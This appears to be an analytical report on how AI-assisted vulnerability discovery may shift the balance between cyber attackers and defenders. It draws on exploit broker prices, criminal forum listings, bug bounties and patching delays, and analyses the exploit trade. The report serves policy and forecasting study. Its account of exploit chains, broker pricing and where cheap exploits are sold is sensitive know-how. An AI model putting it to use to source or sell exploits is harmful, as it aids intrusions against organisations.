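# Forecasting how AI vulnerability discovery shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, from exploit prices, bug bounties and patching times

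## How vulnerabilities are found, sold, reported and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break a program's security, whether to read private data, take control of a machine or stop it from working. Almost every large program contains some. Software makers and independent researchers look for them to fix them, while spy agencies, their suppliers and criminals look for them to break in. These groups also trade in vulnerabilities, and someone who finds one can report it to the software's maker for a reward or sell it to a government. AI models now do a good deal of the searching that once needed scarce specialists, for both attackers and defenders. Which side gains depends on how this trade works and how fixes reach users.

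The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly known vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) as one or more weaknesses that somebody can exploit, causing damage to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Under this definition, a bug that attackers cannot exploit is not a vulnerability.

### One flaw and its possible fates

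In an invented example, a messaging app, several phone makers and a hospital records system all include the same small open-source library for decoding image files. The library reads the picture's size from the file and sets aside that much memory, but it never checks that the picture data fits. If a file gives a small size but contains more data than fits, the library writes past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever the program stored next to it.

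A researcher who notices this has a suspected vulnerability, but she can't yet get into anybody's phone. For that she needs an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or control. For *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) consulted about thirty people from the exploit trade and government on what this takes. A developer has to establish whether the bug does anything useful, whether the exploit works reliably without alerting the target, and how many versions of the product it covers. For a widely used product, the whole job could take six to eighteen months of full-time work. The interviews ended in March 2025, so that figure is a baseline from before the current AI models.

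Even a good exploit may not be enough, because the messaging app runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the phone. An attacker who gets in through the picture still needs a second flaw to leave the sandbox, and perhaps another to control the operating system. A set of exploits used together to get through every layer is called an exploit chain. According to SecurityWeek, attackers chained three or more flaws for a single goal in many of the mobile attacks that Google examined in 2025.

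Suppose the researcher reports the flaw. *Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. She writes to the library's maintainers, who reproduce the flaw and confirm that it is a real vulnerability (a validated finding). They write and test a fix, usually called a patch, then release it with a public notice. The flaw receives a CVE number so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. The phone makers and the hospital then have to install the patch, which the maintainers cannot force them to do. If one of the affected companies runs a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting vulnerabilities so that the maker can fix them, the researcher may also get paid.

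She could instead sell the exploit. Sellers without government contacts normally go through a broker, a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. DeSombre Bernsen found that an exploit may pass through several such middlemen, each adding a mark-up, until the buyer no longer knows who found the flaw and the seller does not know how many governments hold it. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that a buyer who shares an exploit with strangers has a reason to use it quickly, before one of them is caught using it and the flaw comes to light. An exclusive sale costs more, and the buyer has only the seller's word that it is exclusive. Buying exploits is not a marginal practice. Leaked CIA documents showed that the agency had bought four of the fourteen exploits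 it was using against Apple's iOS.

While the buyer uses the exploit in secret, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the product's maker does not know of it or has not fixed it. People also use the word for an exploit of such a flaw. Smeets reserves the term for flaws the maker does not know about, while Google's analysts count any vulnerability that attackers used before a public patch existed, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Google's wider definition suits a study of harm better, since users without a fix are exposed whether or not the maker knows of the flaw.

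The people who hold an exploit can also lose its secrecy through no mistake of their own, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. This is called rediscovery or, in the trade, a bug collision. If the second finder reports the flaw, the maker can fix it, and the exploit gradually stops working for everyone who bought it. If the second finder is another attacker, two groups can exploit the flaw and the maker still doesn't know about it. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought collisions were becoming more common, because a few large companies make most of the products that people search for flaws.

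Once the flaw is public it becomes an n-day, a known vulnerability that usually has a fix which many users have not installed. This is often when most of the attacks begin. Attackers learn from the notice that the flaw exists, and they can locate it by comparing the library's old code with the new. The hospital may still be running the old copy. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. Smeets notes that even capable state agencies still use known flaws for most of their operations.

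Public records cover this life cycle poorly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and looked for a date for each stage. They found a disclosure date for 98% but dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. They found no dates for when someone told the vendor. Vulnerabilities that stay secret are missing altogether, because the CVE Program's rules forbid assigning a CVE number to a vulnerability that nobody expects to make public.

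### Who takes part, and what holds them back

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. These counts exclude attacks that nobody detected. Google could link 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. According to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*, spyware firms were the first to use 15, states 12 and criminals nine, with the other six less certain.

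States are short of skilled people, not money. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees guessed that thousands of individuals worldwide can find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, and that only the low hundreds could learn to do it well. American agencies also insist on very high stealth and reliability, which pushes them towards a few expensive exploits. China buys through looser, decentralised contracts and uses each exploit for longer by continuing to use it as an n-day.

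Spyware firms sell governments finished surveillance products that include the exploits. NSO Group's Pegasus is the best-known example. These firms and the smaller ones that develop exploits have irregular income. A firm may make one or two big sales a year, and each extra week of testing gives the software's maker more time to find and fix the flaw the exploit uses.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that criminals attack when the expected return exceeds the cost, and that until recently most of the cost was skilled human labour. People with the right training could often earn a good living legally, and those who turned to crime risked arrest. There were always more vulnerable companies than attackers with time to attack them. If that is right, many badly defended organisations have been safe mainly because nobody got round to attacking them, and cheap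 AI labour removes that protection.

On the defending side, software makers run short of engineering time because somebody has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against treating a candidate report, an accepted vulnerability and an exploit chain as the same product. For example, assume that an AI system produces 1,000 candidate reports at $1 each, an engineer spends an hour at $100 checking each one, and one in ten is real. Each of the 100 validated findings then costs $1,010, and free AI would reduce that only to $1,000. Only better reports or faster checking would lower the cost much.

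Volunteer maintainers have the same problem but no paid staff to handle it. Commercial products contain many open-source components like the image library, and a few people may maintain one in their spare time. Pesoli and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for these volunteers, because automated tools can increase the number of reports much faster than projects can recruit people to handle them.

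Some organisations install fixes late. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. Having a policy also doesn't guarantee that a business follows it. Old software and thin staffing explain part of the delay, but Murphy and Stone suspect that managers also choose to spend little because they do not expect an attack. That was reasonable for many firms while skilled attackers were scarce.

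### What the offense-defense balance measures

The offense-defense balance is how much harm attackers can do for a given spending on each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give the idea a form that one can measure. Let A be what attackers spend, D what defenders spend, and S the success of the attack, which for present purposes means harm. A function F then gives the expected harm for any pair of budgets:

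E[S] = F(A, D)

One way to measure the balance is to hold both budgets fixed and estimate how much harm results. Another is to fix a level of harm and divide the defenders' budget, D, by the smallest attacker budget, A, that achieves it. A higher ratio means attack is easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders of a product spend $10 million a year and attackers need $2 million to cause $20 million of damage. The ratio is 5. If AI lets attackers do the same damage for $1 million, the ratio rises to 10, a shift towards offense. If AI also helps defenders remove the easy flaws, so that attackers need $4 million, the ratio falls to 2.5. The number of bugs found could rise tenfold in either case, so it doesn't show by itself which way the balance has moved.

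Neither the number of bugs nor the number of attacks measures the balance between attackers and defenders. Healey and Jain (2025) point out in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* that a rise in zero-days caught in use can be bad news, but can also mean that detection has improved, or that defenders patch old flaws so fast that attackers have to keep spending on new ones. A single attack on a phone may also add three zero-days to the total.

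The balance also depends on how much both sides are already spending. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-day discovery, growth in investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The table below illustrates the mechanism with a much simpler model, in which all the numbers are assumed. A product has 100 vulnerabilities, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Defenders fix all the ones they find. The last two columns show how many vulnerabilities attackers can still use on an average machine.

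| Share found by each side | Found by attackers | Usable if every machine gets the fixes | Usable if half the machines do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 49.5 |

With perfect patching, better searching hurts defenders up to the halfway point and helps them after it, but if half the machines are unpatched, it never starts to help them. The table also leaves out the further harm from attackers who learn of a flaw from its fix. Murphy and Stone make a similar objection to the whole literature on the balance between attackers and defenders, which tends to assume that defenders respond to a threat by investing, though many do not.

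Slayton (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that it makes sense to speak of a balance between attackers and defenders only for particular operations between particular adversaries, not for all of computing. Her main case is Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. The largest expense was intelligence about the plant, so cheaper exploits would have saved the attackers only part of the total.

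### Why market data can inform a forecast

Nobody can observe F directly. What one can observe, imperfectly, is what people pay and how long they wait.

Healey and Jain treat rising zero-day prices as a sign of stronger defense, because buyers pay more when working exploits get harder to make. But Pesoli and colleagues point out that price reflects more than production cost. It also depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, whether the sale is exclusive, the legal risk, and whether a stolen password would work instead. Falling prices are ambiguous too. AI may have made exploits cheaper to produce, or vulnerabilities may be rediscovered so often that an exploit doesn't stay secret long enough to be worth much.

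Bounties show what defenders will pay for a report, which is a less finished product than a working exploit chain. Changes in bounty rules show how software makers respond when reports become plentiful. Delays show how long a flaw stays useful, first while it is secret and then while machines lack the patch. Together, these measures narrow the range of ways the balance could be shifting. If exploits became cheaper to make while fixes still took as long to reach users, attackers would get more use out of each dollar, though they might not if flaws also stopped being useful sooner.

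Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that scholars lean towards thinking cyberspace favours offense, but have not reached a consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The forecasting question is whether attackers will be able to do more or less harm, for a given level of spending on each side, as AI makes vulnerabilities cheaper to find and exploits cheaper to write. A foreca​st should also cover which targets would be affected and for how long.

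## What brokers and criminals pay for exploits

Public figures for exploit prices vary widely in reliability. Court files and leaked contracts can show sale prices, the amounts buyers paid. More often, the only public figure is an offer price, the maximum a buyer advertises. Brokers publish offers to attract sellers but keep their purchases secret, so offers greatly outnumber documented sales. Asking prices on criminal forums are less reliable still, because a seller can ask any amount for an exploit that may not work.

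*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) gathers about 150 prices from 2007 to 2026 and grades them by type of source. AI research agents compiled much of the collection. Each price has a reference, but there are errors, such as giving October 2025 as the date of a prison sentence imposed in February 2026. The older figures are good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, but court documents are the better source where they exist.

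### Documented sales

In 2007, security researcher Charlie Miller wrote one of the first public accounts of an exploit sale, describing how he sold an exploit for the core of the Linux operating system. According to the compilation, one US agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and he settled for $50,000 without that condition. The eightfold gap between the two offers suggests that neither side had much idea of a going rate.

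More evidence came from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In 2015 somebody broke into its systems and published its internal emails, and the researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich went through them for exploit purchases. These are the main ones as the compilation records them:

| What Hacking Team bought | Year | Terms | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash exploit | 2013 | Non-exclusive; 50% first, then two monthly payments of 25% | $45,000 |
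| Second Flash exploit, same seller | 2014 | Non-exclusive | $40,000 |
| Third Flash exploit, same seller | 2015 | Non-exclusive; 60% first, then two monthly payments of 20% | $39,000 |
| Windows exploit for gaining higher privileges | 2014 | Exclusive; seller first asked $150,000 | $95,000 |
| Adobe Reader exploit | 2014–15 | Exclusive; listed at $100,000 | $80,500 |
| Adobe Reader exploit joined to one for the operating system's core | 2014 | Not recorded | about $200,000 |

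The two exclusive deals closed at 20% and 37% below the seller's first figure. The sample is small, but it is a reason to treat any asking price as an upper limit. The chain cost about as much as a Reader exploit and a Windows exploit bought separately. Exclusive exploits cost roughly twice as much as non-exclusive ones here, but they were for different products, so the difference can't all be attributed to exclusivity.

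Loeb (2016) reports that Tsyrklevich found a high level of distrust between buyers and sellers. Trust is difficult because a buyer who inspects an exploit before paying learns the secret and may no longer need the seller, while a buyer who pays first may receive something that doesn't work or that the seller has also sold elsewhere. Paying in instalments reduces the buyer's risk, because the buyer can stop paying if the exploit fails or the software's maker fixes the flaw within the first months, but it doesn't prevent the seller from secretly reselling the exploit.

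Governments have disclosed less about what they pay. A leaked US intelligence budget for 2013 included $25.1 million for the National Security Agency's covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. At the known prices of the time, $40,000 to $250,000 each, that would buy about 100 to 630 a year. The FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth $900,000 in 2016 to get into one locked iPhone, according to a Washington Post report in the compilation. Larger sums in news coverage are usually for something other than individual exploits. Mexico, for instance, paid $61 million for NSO Group's Pegasus under 31 contracts over several years. That bought finished surveillance systems, so nobody can work out the price of one exploit from it.

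### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

The best-documented recent sales were of stolen exploit components. Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits only for the US government and selected allies. Peter Williams, a Trenchant employee who became its general manager in October 2024, began copying components from its isolated network onto a portable drive in April 2022. He sold them to a Russian broker under the name "John Taylor". The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) lists seven stolen trade secrets under its first count alone. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

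There were at least eight components in all. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contracts at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and the money Williams received at $1.3 million. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) gives the terms of individual deals from the statement of facts filed with his plea:

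- In April 2022 he signed a first contract for about $240,000, with more to come once the buyer had confirmed that the exploit worked, and further payments for keeping it working.
- In December 2023 he signed one for $2 million.
- In June 2025, while the FBI was already investigating the thefts, he signed one for $500,000, split into $300,000 at first and two later payments of $100,000.

He also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. If every component had its own contract, the five contracts without a published price were worth about $1.3 million in total, an average of roughly $250,000 each.

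The US Treasury later confirmed that the buyer was Operation Zero, a broker based in St Petersburg. In September 2023 it had announced higher payouts, of $200,000 to $20 million, for some phone exploits. The compilation exaggerates the gap between advertised and real prices when it divides $20 million by the average that Williams received per component, about $162,000, and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one. Operation Zero offered $20 million for a complete chain that takes over a phone without the user doing anything, whereas Williams sold components, and nobody has published what products they were for. The average also leaves out payments that were not yet due or that depended on the exploit continuing to work. The court document describes the $2 million contract as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the company had advertised, so in at least one case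 the broker agreed to something like its public price. However, no documented sale comes close to $20 million.

Williams was also an unusual seller. He had not paid to develop the exploits, which would let him accept less than an honest developer could. But he was risking prison and a salary that totaled more than $2.25 million over the same period, which would be a reason to ask for more. It isn't clear which affected the price more.

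The same eight components were worth far more to Trenchant. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department estimated the loss at $35 million. According to Zero Day, that figure came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the tools alone were worth about that much. The company's evidence of its losses remains sealed. The court ordered Williams to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. Trenchant could have sold each exploit to several allied governments and maintained it for years, which helps explain why its loss was several times what Williams received.

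Operation Zero could resell exploits too. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the Treasury found the broker had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. The price a broker pays the finder is therefore a poor guide to what the final user pays, and it may overstate the cost of each attack if several users share the exploit.

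### What brokers advertise

Sales are too rare and too varied to form a price series, so most work on price trends relies on offers. The table below combines figures from the compilation. The 2012 column gives market rates estimated by a journalist in Forbes, assuming an exclusive sale and the newest version of the product. The other columns give the maximum prices that brokers advertised.

| Target | Forbes, 2012 | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
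|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $100,000–250,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $3 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | $30,000–60,000 | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Chrome browser | $80,000–200,000 | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Safari browser | $60,000–150,000 | $80,000 | – | $500,000 | $3.5 million |
| Messaging app, no click needed | – | – | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3–5 million |
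| Microsoft Word | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | – | – |

The table leaves out Miller's $50,000 because none of these lists has a comparable Linux entry. Part of the price rise in the table is payment for a bigger product. In 2012 an "Android exploit" was often a single program, while the recent phone offers are for a chain of exploits that needs no click from the victim and survives a restart.

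*Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) found, according to the compilation, that brokers' published maximum prices grew by about 44% a year. At that rate, prices double in just under two years and rise 38-fold in ten. As a rough check from the table, between the top of the Forbes range in 2012 and the top of Crowdfense's in 2024, offers grew by about 45% a year for Android, 32% for iPhones and 25% for Chrome. Most of the increase in phone prices came before 2020. Between 2019 and 2024, Crowdfense's own maximum rose by only about 18% a year for iPhones, 15% for Chrome and 11% for Android. Only Safari, at about 48%, kept up with the earlier rate. Someone who extended the 44% trend from 2022 to 2026 would have missed that growth in phone prices had already slowed.

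Very few of these buyers still publish comparable lists. The French firm Vupen, whose founder went on to start Zerodium, had wound down by 2015. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025. SecurityWeek found its social media posts deleted and its website reduced to an encryption key. In February 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the Treasury also sanctioned Advance Security Solutions, a broker that operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. Sanctions bar Americans from dealing with these firms and freeze any assets they hold in the US, but they do not force a Russian business to close. Trend Micro's survey of price lists in early 2026 still included Crowdfense, a buyer based in Dubai.

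The latest offers cover narrower products or come from buyers with no track record. In March 2025 Operation Zero advertised up to $500,000 for an exploit that takes over the messaging app Telegram after one click, $1.5 million if it needs no click, and $4 million for a full chain. These prices give some idea of how much more buyers pay for more complete exploits. In August 2025 a new start-up offered $20 million for tools that could break into any smartphone, according to the headline of a TechCrunch article. The compilation cites the same article as evidence that Operation Zero had cut its own top phone offer to $2.5 million. Because the headline is about a different company, the supposed cut needs better evidence before it can be treated as an effect of AI.

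States still buy. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study of the trade's middlemen, reports that many states turn to the open market for these capabilities. The last detailed price list from an established broker dates from 2024, before the AI models that made finding vulnerabilities much cheaper. The table has no later list from the same broker, so its prices before and after those models can't be compared.

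### What criminals ask

Criminal forums are the only part of the market with figures from 2026. Most of their buyers want to make money from many victims, and prices are much lower than brokers' highest offers.

The most careful academic study is Luca Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), which recorded the exploits traded on a prominent Russian cybercrime forum and their prices. Exploits there cost at least as much as legitimate bug-hunting programmes paid for vulnerabilities. Sellers replaced old exploits more slowly than people in the field often assumed, although they were getting faster at releasing exploits for selected new flaws. Allodi also compared the forum with attack data and found that activity around an exploit correlated strongly with its use in the wild. Forum trade is therefore evidence about real attacks, even if many individual listings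 are not. The correlation doesn't show whether trading led to the attacks or sellers concentrated on flaws that attackers already wanted.

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky collected more recent listings and found 547 advertisements to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. About half concerned zero-days or recently patched flaws. *Dark deals*, Kaspersky's slides, gives an average price of about $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a remote machine, and about $60,000 for one that raises an attacker's privileges on a machine already entered. Sellers asked between $60,000 and $250,000 for zero-days of the second type. Exploits for recently patched flaws cost only $500 to $10,000.

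An exploit loses most of its price when a patch is released, and that drop is one of the clearest price signals in the criminal market. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* found that some sellers keep offering a patched exploit for at least two more years, often bundled with other old ones. At these lower prices, criminals with little money can afford exploits that still work against anyone slow to patch.

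BI.ZONE, a Russian security firm, surveyed zero-day listings from January to October 2026 and found that 77% of the vulnerabilities on offer never received a public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Some may be genuine secrets that attackers are still using. Others may be invented, or may be real flaws that the seller described too vaguely for anyone to match with a later notice, so the 77% is not an estimate of how many zero-days remain secret.

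The breakdown by type is less open to doubt because it covers only what sellers advertised. Exploits for running code remotely made up 34% of the listings, and those for raising privileges 27%. Microsoft products accounted for 32%, the website software WordPress for 15%, and the firewall maker Fortinet for 7 or 8%, depending on the account. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются* (Antipov, 2026) reports that nearly all the WordPress listings were for third-party plugins, with only one for the core program. One advertisement offered seven flaws in plugins for subscriptions and logins. Sellers said that 34% of the exploits needed no password, and 44% of the listings concerned systems reachable from the internet. Some deals closed in under six hours. The survey contains no independent confirmation that the exploits worked. The product shares in Antipov's account add up to 105%, so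 they are best read as approximate.

*10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), by Positive Technologies, another Russian security firm, gives asking prices from a selection of advertisements from May of that year. Sellers wanted $200,000 for an exploit against Microsoft's Exchange mail server, $105,000 for one against the WordPress core and $80,000 for one against Joomla, a rival website program. The listings show that some sellers were still asking six-figure sums well after AI models had begun finding vulnerabilities in quantity, though ten listings from one month cannot establish a trend.

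Fraud makes all these numbers less reliable. A seller can advertise an exploit that does not exist, and a high price may make it look more credible. *Dark deals* says prices depend partly on the seller's reputation, as well as the type of exploit, how widespread and important the target is, and how many copies the seller will sell. Many forums also offer escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the exploit is shown to work. *Dark deals* describes escrow as a partial remedy because it depends on the honesty of whoever runs it.

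### Phones and browsers compared with firewalls and websites

Prices for phone exploits rose steeply, but those for some other products barely moved. In 2014 Hacking Team paid $95,000 for exclusive use of a Windows privilege-escalation exploit. Two years later KrebsOnSecurity (2016) found a criminal seller asking $90,000 for a zero-day that supposedly affected every version of Windows. Kaspersky's price range for privilege-escalation zero-days in 2023 and 2024 starts at $60,000. Over roughly the same decade, the top advertised price for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 to $7 million.

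Exploit prices for website software show the same pattern. In 2019, Zerodium offered up to $100,000 for an exploit that took over WordPress, Joomla or Drupal. In May 2026, sellers were asking $105,000 for a WordPress exploit and $80,000 for a Joomla one. The comparison is loose because it sets a buyer's maximum against sellers' asking prices, but growth of 44% a year would have raised $100,000 to about $1.3 million by then.

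Exploits for devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and gateways for remote workers, are also cheap. The compilation records a 2024 forum listing for an exploit against FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's firewalls. The seller asked about $30,000 for a non-exclusive copy and $60,000 for exclusive rights. It is rare to see both prices for the same exploit. Even the exclusive price was about a hundredth of what Crowdfense advertised for an iPhone exploit chain that year.

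Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* calls the price of firewall exploits a structural anomaly because it is low "relative to the strategic access they provide". One exploit can open the way into an entire organisation. The report argues that the low price helps explain why state-sponsored spies have come to prefer such devices as targets.

The prices make more sense if they mostly reflect what exploits cost to make and how many people can make them. Few teams can build a complete exploit chain for a phone. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the stealth that American agencies require adds to the cost and keeps demand high for the best work. A plugin maintained by a few volunteers may have only one layer of protection, and many people can find flaws in it. If a dozen sellers can supply similar exploits, none of them can charge what an exploit is worth to the buyer,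 so a cheap exploit can still do a great deal of damage.

The most expensive exploits are not necessarily the most important for a forecast. If the price of a phone exploit chain fell by $3 million, a few more governments might be able to afford it. But if the price of a firewall exploit fell from $60,000 to $6,000, far more buyers could enter the market, and each might attack thousands of organisations.

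### What an exploit price measures

Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, starts *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) from the claim that "a vulnerability has no intrinsic price". Its worth depends on what a particular buyer expects to gain from using it, which sets the most that buyer will pay. The least a seller will accept depends on the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit, the legal risk, and what other buyers would pay. A deal is possible only when the buyer's maximum is above the seller's minimum.

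A simple formula makes the relation explicit. Let c be the lowest price the seller will accept, v the buyer's expected gain, and θ (theta) the share of the difference that the seller manages to obtain, from 0 to 1. The price P is then:

P = c + θ(v − c)

The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, with θ set to 0.5 so that the buyer and seller split the difference equally. The last column is the gain they share.

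| Situation | c | v | Price | v − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| AI makes the exploit cheaper to produce | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Others find and fix the flaw sooner | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| The product becomes harder to break | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.3 |
| Targets keep more valuable data on the product | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.35 | 1.9 |

The price falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but attackers are better off in one and worse off in the other. Rising prices are ambiguous too. Healey and Jain interpret them as a success for defenders, which fits the fourth row but not the fifth, where the product is no harder to break and attackers gain.

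Competition among sellers can also lower exploit prices. Suppose that AI allows many more people to write the exploit, while the production cost stays at $0.4 million and the buyer's gain at $2.0 million. If sellers now obtain only a tenth of the difference, the price falls from $1.2 million to $560,000. The exploit is as hard to make as before and does just as much damage, but the buyer keeps more of the profit.

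Advertised prices can hide a change in supply, because a broker can leave its maximum offer in place and buy fewer exploits. If AI suddenly gave a broker many more good iPhone exploits to choose from, its public price list might stay the same for months. Knowing how many exploits brokers buy would help, but an increase could have more than one cause. Cheaper production should lead to more sales, but so might shorter useful lives, because a spy agency that wants uninterrupted access would have to replace its exploits more often.

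Contract terms may be a better guide, because buyers who expect exploits to stop working sooner have more reason to hold back part of the payment. Hacking Team deferred half the price of a Flash exploit in 2013 and 40% in 2015, and Operation Zero deferred 40% of its $500,000 contract in June 2025. Three contracts for different products are far too few to show that expectations stayed the same, but they give a baseline. Deferrals of 70 or 80% in contracts from 2026 or later would suggest that buyers now expected a secret exploit to fail within months. If prices fell but the deferred share stayed the same, that would point more towards cheaper production. Such contracts normally become public only through a leak or a prosecution, which in the Williams case came more than three years after the first sale.

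## What software makers pay for reports of flaws

Software makers compete with brokers for some of the same researchers, but they pay bounties for reports of flaws, not finished exploits. Google began paying bounties in 2010, Facebook in 2011, Microsoft in 2013 and Apple in 2016, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study of when bounties benefit a company.

### How a bounty is set and paid

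In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) describe how Google, where they work, pays for reports of flaws. The company publishes a table of maximum rewards, which depend on how sensitive the product is and what the flaw would let an attacker do. Engineers check each report, and reviewers then adjust the payment for factors such as the report's quality and how hard the attack would be in practice. Most reports don't lead to a fix, and those that do usually earn well below the maximum. Before July 2024, the top posted reward was $31,337, but flaws in the most sensitive tier earned about $7,400 on average.

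Makers normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. Sridhar and Ng point out in *Hacking for good* (2021) that a researcher can do a great deal of work and get nothing because someone else reported the same flaw earlier. This risk grows when the maker is slow to fix flaws, since others have longer to find them. If there is a 30% chance that somebody has already reported a flaw, a $1,000 bounty is worth $700 to the researcher on average.

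A researcher who reports a flaw gives up the chance to sell it as an exclusive secret and to collect payments for upkeep, such as the $10,000 a month that Operation Zero agreed to pay Peter Williams. In return, she can skip months of work making an exploit reliable and doesn't have to trust a buyer who may stop paying. She can usually take public credit, which helps her find a job. A bounty programme's published rules also give her some legal protection. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of the top researchers on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms. Nearly 25% had held back a vulnerability for fear of legal trouble because the affected company had no such rules.

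### Top rewards and yearly totals

Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and Pesoli and colleagues put the increase over 2024 at more than 40%. Microsoft paid $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*). Its largest single award was $200,000 (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год*). HackerOne's clients had paid $100 million by May 2020, and in 2025 HackerOne reported payments of $81 million for a single year. Apple said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $35 million since opening its programme to the public in 2020.

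These sums are small compared with broker prices. One iPhone exploit chain at Crowdfense's top advertised price of $7 million would cost about 40% of what Google paid for all its reports in 2025. The table below compares the largest bounties with Crowdfense's 2024 offers. The Google figures come from Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, and Apple announced its figure in October 2025.

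| Target | Top bounty | Top broker offer, 2024 | Broker offer divided by bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $2 million before bonuses | $7 million | 3.5 |
| Android phone | $1.5 million | $5 million | 3.3 |
| Chrome browser | $250,000 | $3 million | 12 |

The bounties on phones are closer to broker prices than one might expect. Apple's bonuses can take its reward above $5 million, for instance if the exploit also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack. But Google pays $1.5 million only for an exploit that takes over a Pixel phone without a click, defeats the phone's separate security chip and survives a restart. An exploit that doesn't survive a restart earns up to $750,000. For Chrome, a bonus of up to $250,128 for beating one particular memory protection would bring the broker price down from twelve times the bounty to six.

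These are all maximums, and few people collect them. Google did pay the full $250,000 for a Chrome exploit that the security firm XBOW built with an OpenAI model, as Cubbins (2026) reports in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*. Typical bounties on HackerOne were a few hundred dollars in Sridhar and Ng's data.

### Whether higher rewards bring more reports

The elasticity of supply measures how strongly supply responds to price. It is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. If doubling the reward brings 20% more valid reports, the elasticity is 0.2.

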